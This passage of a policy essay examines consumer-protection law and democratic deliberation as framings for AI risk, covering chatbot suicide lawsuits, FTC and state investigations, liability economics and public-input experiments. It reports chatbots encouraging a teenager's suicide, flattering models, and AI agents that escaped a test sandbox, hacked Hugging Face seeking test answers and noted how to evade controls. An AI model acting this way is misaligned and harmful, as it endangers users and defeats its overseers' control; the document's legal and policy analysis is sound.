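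Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he defends building AI by pointing to competition. In his essay, published the day before, he argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Coxon's fourth post had described the same belief as the trap that keeps Anthropic racing, so Amodei is defending the company with the premise Coxon used to accuse it. He therefore proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing, and then coordinate limits on the pace of progress with one another and eventually with other countries. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". If the existential-risk argument is right, the evaluators could catch warning signs, but slowing down depends on agreements that did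 not yet exist.

The charge of marketing is harder to make against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they sell no AI and want nobody to build a superintelligence. Advocates can also reply, correctly, that a motive explains why someone speaks but does not make the danger less real. Still, an outsider who cannot judge the technical case has little to go on except what the speaker stands to lose. By that test, Christiano's warning is hard to read as an advertisement. He was on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee when he said, as a private citizen, that laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" until they could protect them from theft. He thought fixing their security would take months, possibly a year, and admitted that few people shared his view.

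## Consumer protection: AI as a product that must be safe

Most people who have sued AI companies say that a company sold something dangerous or made untrue promises about it, and they ask a judge to make the company pay or change. They say little or nothing about extinction. In this framing, AI is a product like a car, a medicine or a social media app. The problem is a defect, the maker is responsible for it, and the remedy is some mixture of compensation, penalties and testing before release.

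The consumer protection framing has a practical advantage over a warning of extinction, because most of the laws it relies on already exist. A parent or a state can sue over harm that has already happened, without persuading anyone that superintelligence is a threat. But judges and legislators developed those laws for harms that a company could pay for, and the laws work less well as the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

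### How a chatbot became a product

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google that October, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Much of the early argument was about whether a chatbot is a product. American product liability law developed around physical objects, and courts have usually refused to apply it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. Character Technologies similarly argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design,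 such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the parties settled and that the suit prompted many others. A settlement pays the family but leaves the legal question unresolved, because no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling and other judges are free to disagree with it.

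Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They said OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. They also alleged that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch the model ahead of a Google product. OpenAI denied liability that November, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

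Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the Raines' case, has filed many more. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count a dozen of its suits against OpenAI in California before October 2026 and say the courts have consolidated many of them into a single proceeding. The group expects its four newest cases to join that proceeding. It says one of the four concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

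In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC was using its power to study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing. Such studies can take years. One on social media companies began in December 2020, and the FTC published its report in September 2024.

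### From teenagers to runaway agents

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, in separate but coordinated cases that share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI told people, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. The states allege harms including encouragement of suicide and violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice, bad tax advice and the collection of children's data. They also accuse OpenAI of building models that flatter users and mimic emotion so that people become dependent on them.

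The same complaints also raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes, an issue unrelated to teenagers. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of such agents. The states were responding to an incident in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

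California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face thinks they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, only 27 of which it had disclosed to the public.

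Bonta tries to keep the case within the consumer protection framing. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, put them in an insecure environment and did not monitor them properly. He thus treats the agents as a hazard, like chemicals in a badly built tank.

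OpenAI's reply comes closer to the vocabulary of the existential-risk argument. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a statement to the Associated Press in which the company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, described its efforts to address "misaligned model activity" and said the suit singled OpenAI out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. OpenAI has more reason than the state to emphasize misalignment, because a problem that nobody in the industry has solved is a better excuse than a sandbox that OpenAI could have built properly.

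The FTC also confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation it had opened that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each 50-page subpoena covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. It was still gathering evidence at that point. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

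### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a product liability case the plaintiff must show a defect, causation and damage.

Lawyers recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a cracked bottle, and it rarely matters for AI because every copy of a model is the same. A failure to warn is the lack of an adequate warning about a product's risks. Most of the chatbot cases depend on the third kind, a design defect, for which American courts use two tests. Some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Others weigh its risks against its usefulness, and many of these require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. The Raines argued that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI could also have designed it to end conversations about self-harm.

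If, as the misalignment premise holds, nobody yet knows how to train a system that reliably stays within its instructions, a plaintiff cannot point to a safer model as the required alternative design. The plaintiff's case weakens as the technical problem gets harder. Bonta avoids this difficulty by challenging the isolation and monitoring around the model, which plainly could have been better, but this approach works only as long as containment works.

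To prove causation, a plaintiff must show both that the harm would not have happened without the defect and that the link between them is close enough for a court to hold the maker responsible. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke this link. The families reply that the death was foreseeable, and that the maker could see it coming in a way the parents could not. In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI contests both points, citing Adam's earlier troubles and the warnings ChatGPT gave him.

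In product liability law, damage usually means death, injury or harm to property. A plaintiff who has lost only money generally has to sue under another branch of law, and someone whom a company has only exposed to a risk usually has no claim at all. This matters for catastrophes because if a laboratory took a 1% risk of killing everyone and no harm resulted, nobody would have a product liability case.

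The maker also holds most of the evidence, which is partly why the European Union has rewritten its rules. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective once the claimant has shown that it likely was.

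### Unfair and deceptive practices

A regulator can act without an injured plaintiff. The FTC, for example, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and unfairness and deception have separate tests.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Hugging Face breach shows how this test might apply. Hugging Face's customers could hardly have avoided an attack that came from another company's experiments. Research on hacking has benefits, since defenders need to know what models can do, but the practice in question is testing in a weak sandbox, and stronger isolation would have kept most of those benefits. Substantial injury would be harder to show. Access to five datasets may not qualify, so the FTC would probably have to argue that the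 practice was *likely* to cause something worse.

A fair precedent is a 2015 federal appeals court ruling that the FTC could treat a hotel company's poor data security as unfair, after hackers had stolen guests' card details. But in 2018 another court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to keep its data reasonably secure, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to keep AI agents under control could fail for the same reason, unless someone can specify what control consists of.

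A company's practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. Deception is easier to prove than a defect, because lawyers can compare what the company promised with what it did. Bonta makes this kind of argument when he compares 80 incidents with 27 disclosures.

The law against deception is also easier to avoid, because a company can comply by making no promises about safety or by admitting the danger. When Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, he gave its customers a reason to worry but made it harder for them to say that the company had misled them on that point. The law therefore improves what the public knows about a dangerous system but may not reduce the danger.

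The money at stake varies enormously with how a court counts. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and has to win an order first and penalise a breach of it later. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which would not trouble a company of OpenAI's size. But in an earlier case about surgical mesh, a California judge counted misleading communications one at a time, found about 275,000 of them, and imposed $344 million. An appeal court left $302 million of that in place. Bonta is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and, more usefully from the point of view of safety, for court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models.

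### Approval before sale

All these remedies come after the harm, or at least after the conduct. But a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective.

The system began with a disaster in 1937, when an American firm dissolved a drug in a sweet, poisonous liquid without testing its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal. Inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none. The FDA therefore had to treat a mass poisoning as deceptive labelling. State lawyers are now doing something somewhat similar with AI. In 1938 Congress required makers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused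 severe birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof of effectiveness and explicit FDA approval.

A drug developer now tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, asks permission to begin trials on people, runs them in three phases with increasing numbers of volunteers, and submits the results for review. The developer has to prove safety at each step, and the drug stays off the market if the evidence is poor. Sam Altman proposed something similar to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, with an agency that would license the most capable AI models. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, explicitly made the comparison with the FDA.

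For anyone who accepts the irreversibility premise, pre-market approval is the part of consumer law that matters, because it is the only part designed to act before anybody gets hurt. But it is hard to apply to AI. Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model has no set dose or purpose, and its users keep connecting it to new tools. An AI system might also behave well because it is in a trial, as Bostrom feared, which a drug cannot do.

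Tests can miss important problems even when a model does nothing to deceive its testers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users absurdly, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with a small group of users, though some expert testers had said something felt slightly off.

Economists also object to the delays that approval causes. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients lost more from the delay than they gained in safety. Others have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Applied to AI, the objection would be that requiring approval delays useful systems and protects the companies that can afford the paperwork. If some mistakes are permanent, as the existential-risk argument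 holds, a regulator should accept delays to many products to avoid one such mistake. A reader who doubts the argument has no reason to accept so much delay.

The most useful part of the medical model may be the FDA's control over trials, which the model's advocates seldom mention. The FDA controls trials as well as sales because the first people a drug can hurt are those the company tests it on. A rule modelled on permission to begin trials would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one in the Medicare breach, whereas a law that starts at sale would have missed them.

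### Which premises the framing carries

Campaigners for safe products and people who fear an AI takeover use different vocabulary, but both want outsiders to test a system before release, and both think its maker knows things about it that nobody else can see. Lawsuits can help bring that information out. The figure of 80 incidents, for example, reached the public because a state had investigated. But Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages.

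The misalignment premise is implicit in these cases. The states say that OpenAI made its chatbots flattering to keep people using them. OpenAI attributed the flattery in its April 2025 update to giving users' thumbs-up ratings too much weight in training, which rewarded agreeable answers. Both could be true, but they call for different responses. A penalty gives the company a reason to change behaviour it chose. If training produced behaviour that nobody chose, as the misalignment premise predicts, a penalty gives the company a reason to look for a fix but does not ensure that it will find one.

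The consumer protection framing leaves out power-seeking. The California Attorney General comes close to including it by describing models that take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks", which is nearly a definition of an instrumental goal. But a court does not need to know why the agents broke out, only that OpenAI should have expected it, which makes the case easier to win. Like the comparison with nuclear weapons, this framing also encourages people to think that the hazard will stay the same while engineers repair it.

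The other premises appear as background. Bonta mentions the industry's attempts to have AI build its own successors, and quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thus puts capability and irreversibility before a judge in a suit about business practices, though he doesn't have to prove either to win. Competition appears in the Raines' claim about rushed testing. The consumer protection framing can help with competition, because a safety rule that applies to every seller in a market removes the advantage of skipping the tests, though it doesn't affect a rival that sells elsewhere.

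The consumer-protection framing fits two kinds of case poorly. The first is harm to people who never bought the product. American courts have let injured bystanders sue manufacturers since the 1960s, so a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes can sue its maker. But the bystander's claim still requires a product that somebody has put on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. The second is a model that a company uses only internally. This stage is particularly important in the existential-risk argument, because a system could escape, or speed up the building of a more dangerous one, without ever having a customer.

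Bonta's answer is public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. It doesn't require a sale, and the remedy is an order to remove the hazard. It is hard to predict whether this will work. California courts used the doctrine to make paint companies pay for removing lead from houses, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend it to the marketing of opioids and overturned a $465 million judgment. New state laws on frontier AI, which require published safety plans, address some of the same risks without relying on public nuisance.

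### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a perfect liability law, under which every victim sued and won, would stop deterring at a certain point. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can lose only what it has. Suppose it is worth W and runs a risk p of causing harm H. The most it can expect to pay is

p × min(H, W)

Once H exceeds W, a worse accident doesn't increase the expected cost. For example, a hypothetical company worth $100 billion might have a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year.

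| Harm if the accident happens (H) | Expected harm to other people (p × H) | Most the company can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |

Suppose a safety measure would remove the risk completely and cost $500 million a year. In the last row, it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so everyone else would want the company to buy it. But the company would save at most $100 million, so it would not buy the measure if it considered only money.

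Shavell noticed that the type of liability matters too. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless. A cheaper measure might cost $75 million and cut the risk by half, from 0.1% to 0.05%. Under strict liability, the company's expected payment falls from $100 million to $50 million, which does not justify spending $75 million. Under negligence, if courts regard the measure as reasonable care, buying it removes the liability altogether, so the company spends $75 million to save $100 million. Negligence therefore works better here, provided that a court can say what reasonable care is, but experts disagree about that for frontier AI.

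The owners already have a reason to be careful to avoid extinction, because they would die along with everyone else. Liability adds nothing to that reason, since nobody would be left to sue them.

Character.AI shows on a small scale how quickly W can shrink. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million of debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits were one reason, though the company mainly blamed the cost of development. A family that won a large verdict against it now would have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. Garcia's lawyers had also sued Google, which had paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal that took back the founders, and Conway had let those claims proceed. Suing a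 richer defendant is sensible when there is one, but no defendant could pay for a $10 trillion accident.

### Weil's proposal and the objections to it

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts Shavell's point and tries to get around it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Developers of advanced AI would be strictly liable for the dangers particular to it, so plaintiffs would not have to prove a defect. If a system did limited harm through a failure that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the company had taken.

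The invented company can show how this might work. Its liability already covers the first $100 billion of a $10 trillion accident. The part it can ignore has an expected value of

0.001 × ($10 trillion − $0.1 trillion) = $9.9 billion

Suppose the same weakness also has a 50% chance each year of causing a minor accident that costs $100 million. To make the company account for the missing $9.9 billion, a court would have to award punitive damages of $9.9 billion ÷ 0.5, or $19.8 billion, each time the minor accident happened. The company could pay that, and the $500 million safety measure would look cheap by comparison. The proposal could also persuade executives who consider a catastrophe impossible, because they have seen minor accidents and may believe another could happen.

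Weil's method works only if minor accidents are fairly common and courts can connect them with the larger danger. If the chance of a minor accident were 10%, the award would have to be $99 billion, nearly everything the company owns. At 5%, it would have to be $198 billion, which is more than the company owns, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

The existential-risk argument gives a reason to doubt that such warnings will come. A system that behaves well while it is weak would cause few small accidents of the relevant kind. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by training agents not to break into websites while leaving in place whatever led them to do so. Weil recognizes this difficulty and would impose the heaviest damages where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk, but a judge would have to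 identify those cases. The events of 2026 somewhat support Weil's view, since 80 losses of control at one company are plenty of warnings, and they came from agents that bypassed barriers to finish a task.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Specialists' estimates differ widely, and a jury that chose 1% rather than 0.01% would make the award a hundred times larger. Weil can answer that leaving the risk out treats its probability as zero, which few specialists would defend.

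The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and in the example they are 198 times as large. In 1993 it had upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did, which supports Weil's argument. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the case. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so legislatures or state courts would have to change that rule.

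Weil would also require insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. An insurer has to estimate the risk before an accident happens, and it can demand tests or refuse cover. If the law barred companies from training or releasing a model without insurance, an insurer's refusal would work much like the FDA's, except that a private firm would make the decision. Shavell's problem would apply to the insurer too, because it could go bankrupt and so would have little reason to charge for losses beyond its own assets.

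## Democratic deliberation: who decides, and with whose consent

Some critics of the AI industry object that a court, a regulator or an insurer can let a dangerous system go ahead without asking the people it might harm. They say a few companies are exposing everyone on Earth to a risk of catastrophe, and that nobody may do so without the consent of the people exposed. In their view, careful engineering and good insurance would not be enough, because the companies would still have decided on everyone's behalf.

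Others argue that ordinary people, given information and time, should help set the rules for AI. This claim about procedure often appears alongside the claim about consent, but neither implies the other. A campaigner who wants a prohibition may be content with a referendum or even an opinion poll. A company can invite a thousand people to discuss how its chatbot should behave without letting them decide whether it builds the next one.

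### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public consent is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which appeared on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The 30-word statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute has counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

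The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, several evangelical leaders and Prince Harry.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" (Hardin, 2026). Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition about science but not the one about the public, because people could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe,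 perhaps because they did not want to live alongside one.

The two conditions are separate vetoes, but it is unclear how anyone would exercise the public veto, because the Statement does not specify whether "the public" means Americans or everybody, how much support counts as strong, or who would measure it. The definition of superintelligence also varies. In the Statement's preamble, it outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In the release, it does so on "most" of them, which a system would achieve sooner.

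The institute released a poll at the same time. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, classes 64% as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. These people thought that nobody should develop it until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Those who said "never" made up 30% of the whole sample. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure presumably counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", a result highlighted in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). But the other 95% include roughly 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, 16% whom the pollsters call ambiguous,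 and people who were unsure.

Polls can show that companies lack public consent to build superintelligence, but they are a poor way of giving that consent. The polling company Public First found that only 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and that 44% had not known the leading laboratories were trying, so could hardly have consented to it. Answers also depend on the options a pollster offers. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. The Statement's conditional prohibition lies between a ban and such measures, so its supporters and its critics can both cite majorities in polls.

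The demand for consent has since become part of a longer programme. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), produced at a meeting in New Orleans that January, repeats both conditions. It adds that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society need "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". The organisations endorsing it include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Most of the endorsing organisations do not specialise in AI, and they can demand consent without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

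### Does a risk to everyone need everyone's consent?

The closest comparison is with medical ethics. A doctor may not enrol a patient in a trial without permission, even if the drug would probably help, because the patient has the right to decide which risks to run. Jacob Coxon applied something like this principle to AI when he said that private companies should not make such a decision alone. In one respect the case for consent seems even stronger for AI, because a patient can decline the trial, but somebody who never uses a chatbot would still be exposed to a misaligned superintelligence.

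Taken literally, the principle is too strict. If everyone exposed to a risk of death had to agree to it, one refusal among eight billion people would stop any AI project, and one pedestrian could stop all driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a weaker rule, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving more or less qualifies, because most people impose the risk on one another and nearly all of them benefit from roads. Superintelligence would qualify less easily, because a few thousand people would be imposing the risk on everyone else, and nobody has guaranteed that everyone would share the benefits.

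Defenders of the consent claim therefore usually mean collective consent, given through a vote or by a legislature. This is workable but weaker than a patient's consent, because a majority can commit a minority that said no. It also requires an electorate. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so Congress could authorise the companies under American law without the consent of the other 96%.

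The industry is most persuaded by the objection that a prohibition also imposes risks. Dario Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits, and a patient who dies waiting for a cure never agreed to the delay. Defenders of consent can reply that extinction is permanent, unlike a prohibition, which a legislature can lift the next year. For humanity as a whole, mistakenly prohibiting AI therefore differs from mistakenly building it, but the patient's death is also permanent.

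### How a deliberative process works

People who answer a poll may have thought about the question for only a few seconds. In 1988, the political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll, which measures what a representative group thinks after studying and discussing an issue. Citizens' assemblies follow similar steps but usually last longer and end with written recommendations.

Organisers begin by inviting thousands of people at random. Few accept, and the ones who do tend to be more interested in politics than average, so the organisers usually make a second draw from the volunteers to match the population by age, sex, education and region. Chance alone would not ensure a good match in a small group. A purely random panel of 65 people would have no member from a community that makes up 5% of the population about one time in 28:

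0.95⁶⁵ ≈ 0.036

Participants then receive briefing material that advisers with opposing views have checked. For AI, this is the hardest step to do fairly, because the advisers disagree about whether there is an existential risk. Participants will talk about extinction if the material opens with it, but will probably talk about jobs and privacy if the material leaves it out.

Participants discuss the issue in small groups, with a moderator who stops anyone from dominating. Each group agrees on questions to put to experts, who answer in front of everyone. In a deliberative poll, participants end by privately answering the same questionnaire they answered at the start, and nobody asks them to reach agreement. The first national deliberative poll brought about 300 people to Manchester for a weekend in 1994 to discuss crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective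 way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

What happens after a deliberative exercise depends on whoever commissioned it. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas ran eight deliberative polls, in which the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies and their regulators used the results in their plans, and Texas went on to lead the country in wind power. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them, although its members had done at least as much work as the participants in Texas.

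The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that the more participants learn, the less they resemble the public they represent, which is a particular problem for consent. If 300 people change their minds over a weekend, millions of others have not, and asking those others to accept the new view is asking them to defer blindly. An assembly's conclusions are therefore good evidence of what the public would think if it had time to study a question, but somebody still has to put the question to the public to get its consent. Ireland did this with abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens voted on it in 2017, and the whole electorate voted 13 months later.

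### Companies that asked the public

The best-documented attempt to train an AI system on public input used Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model learns by judging its own answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023, staff at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write the list.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. After casting 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252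 votes, fewer than 40 each on average. They couldn't reply to one another, so this was deliberation in a much weaker sense than Fishkin's.

After the team had removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or off the subject, 275 statements remained. Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The team then scored each statement by multiplying the probability that a member of one group agreed with it by the same probability for the other group:

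score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose that 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agree with a statement. If the larger group contains two-thirds of the participants, about 77% of all participants agree, enough to win any ordinary vote. But the score multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, giving 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, which is below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups would need about 85% agreement in each to reach that cut-off. The legal analysis *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, but it protects only the groups that the software detects, and it discards everything on which those groups disagree.

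The researchers also made some choices without the public. They set the cut-off so that the new constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. An agent with an email account can, so the public might now have strong views on a question that the team could reasonably drop in 2023.

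About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible, and wrote more principles about what a model should do than about what it should avoid. The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the project into the constitution for its commercial Claude models.

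Huang and colleagues admit that they had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this. In its own tests, models trained this way kept to prohibitions fairly well but struggled with principles that told them what to do, the form the public had favoured.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams applied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), several of the ten winners found that opinions shifted from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. One team used repeated rounds of discussion to write guidelines that had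 more than 72% support among Democrats, among independents and among Republicans, even on vaccine information. Two teams reported that taking part made people more confident that the public could help guide AI.

OpenAI then set up its own team. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. The researchers compared these rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposals and, after an internal review, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

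OpenAI had some good reasons for an internal review, since people judging one answer at a time cannot see whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate voters on a mass scale. But OpenAI also explained that the higher a rule ranks in the Model Spec's order of priority, the less likely the company is to change it in response to the public. It never checked the final proposals with the participants, and it conceded that such an automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes this work as a way to "help keep humanity in control", although the public participants only advised the staff who made the decisions.

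Meta came closest to Fishkin's design, because it worked with the Stanford laboratory that he directs. Its first community forum, in 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, another forum asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about AI chatbots. They read briefing material, talked in small groups over video, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Majorities in each country accepted chatbots that remember past conversations, as long as users know. This finding suited Meta, which was building such chatbots, although an independent laboratory ran the forum and published the results. Meta kept the right to decide what to do with the results.

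None of these companies asked participants whether to build more capable systems at all. Competition helps explain why, since a company that let the public veto its next model would fall behind any rival that did not. Asking people how a chatbot should behave carries very little risk for the company.

### Assemblies that governments run

A government can give participants more influence than a company is likely to. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to ask about online scams, many of which used AI-generated videos of famous people. About 450 volunteers, chosen to match the population, met online in groups of ten. They wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to share liability for losses, and parliament passed a law with similar requirements that July. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has continued to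 discuss such assemblies abroad, for example in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026).

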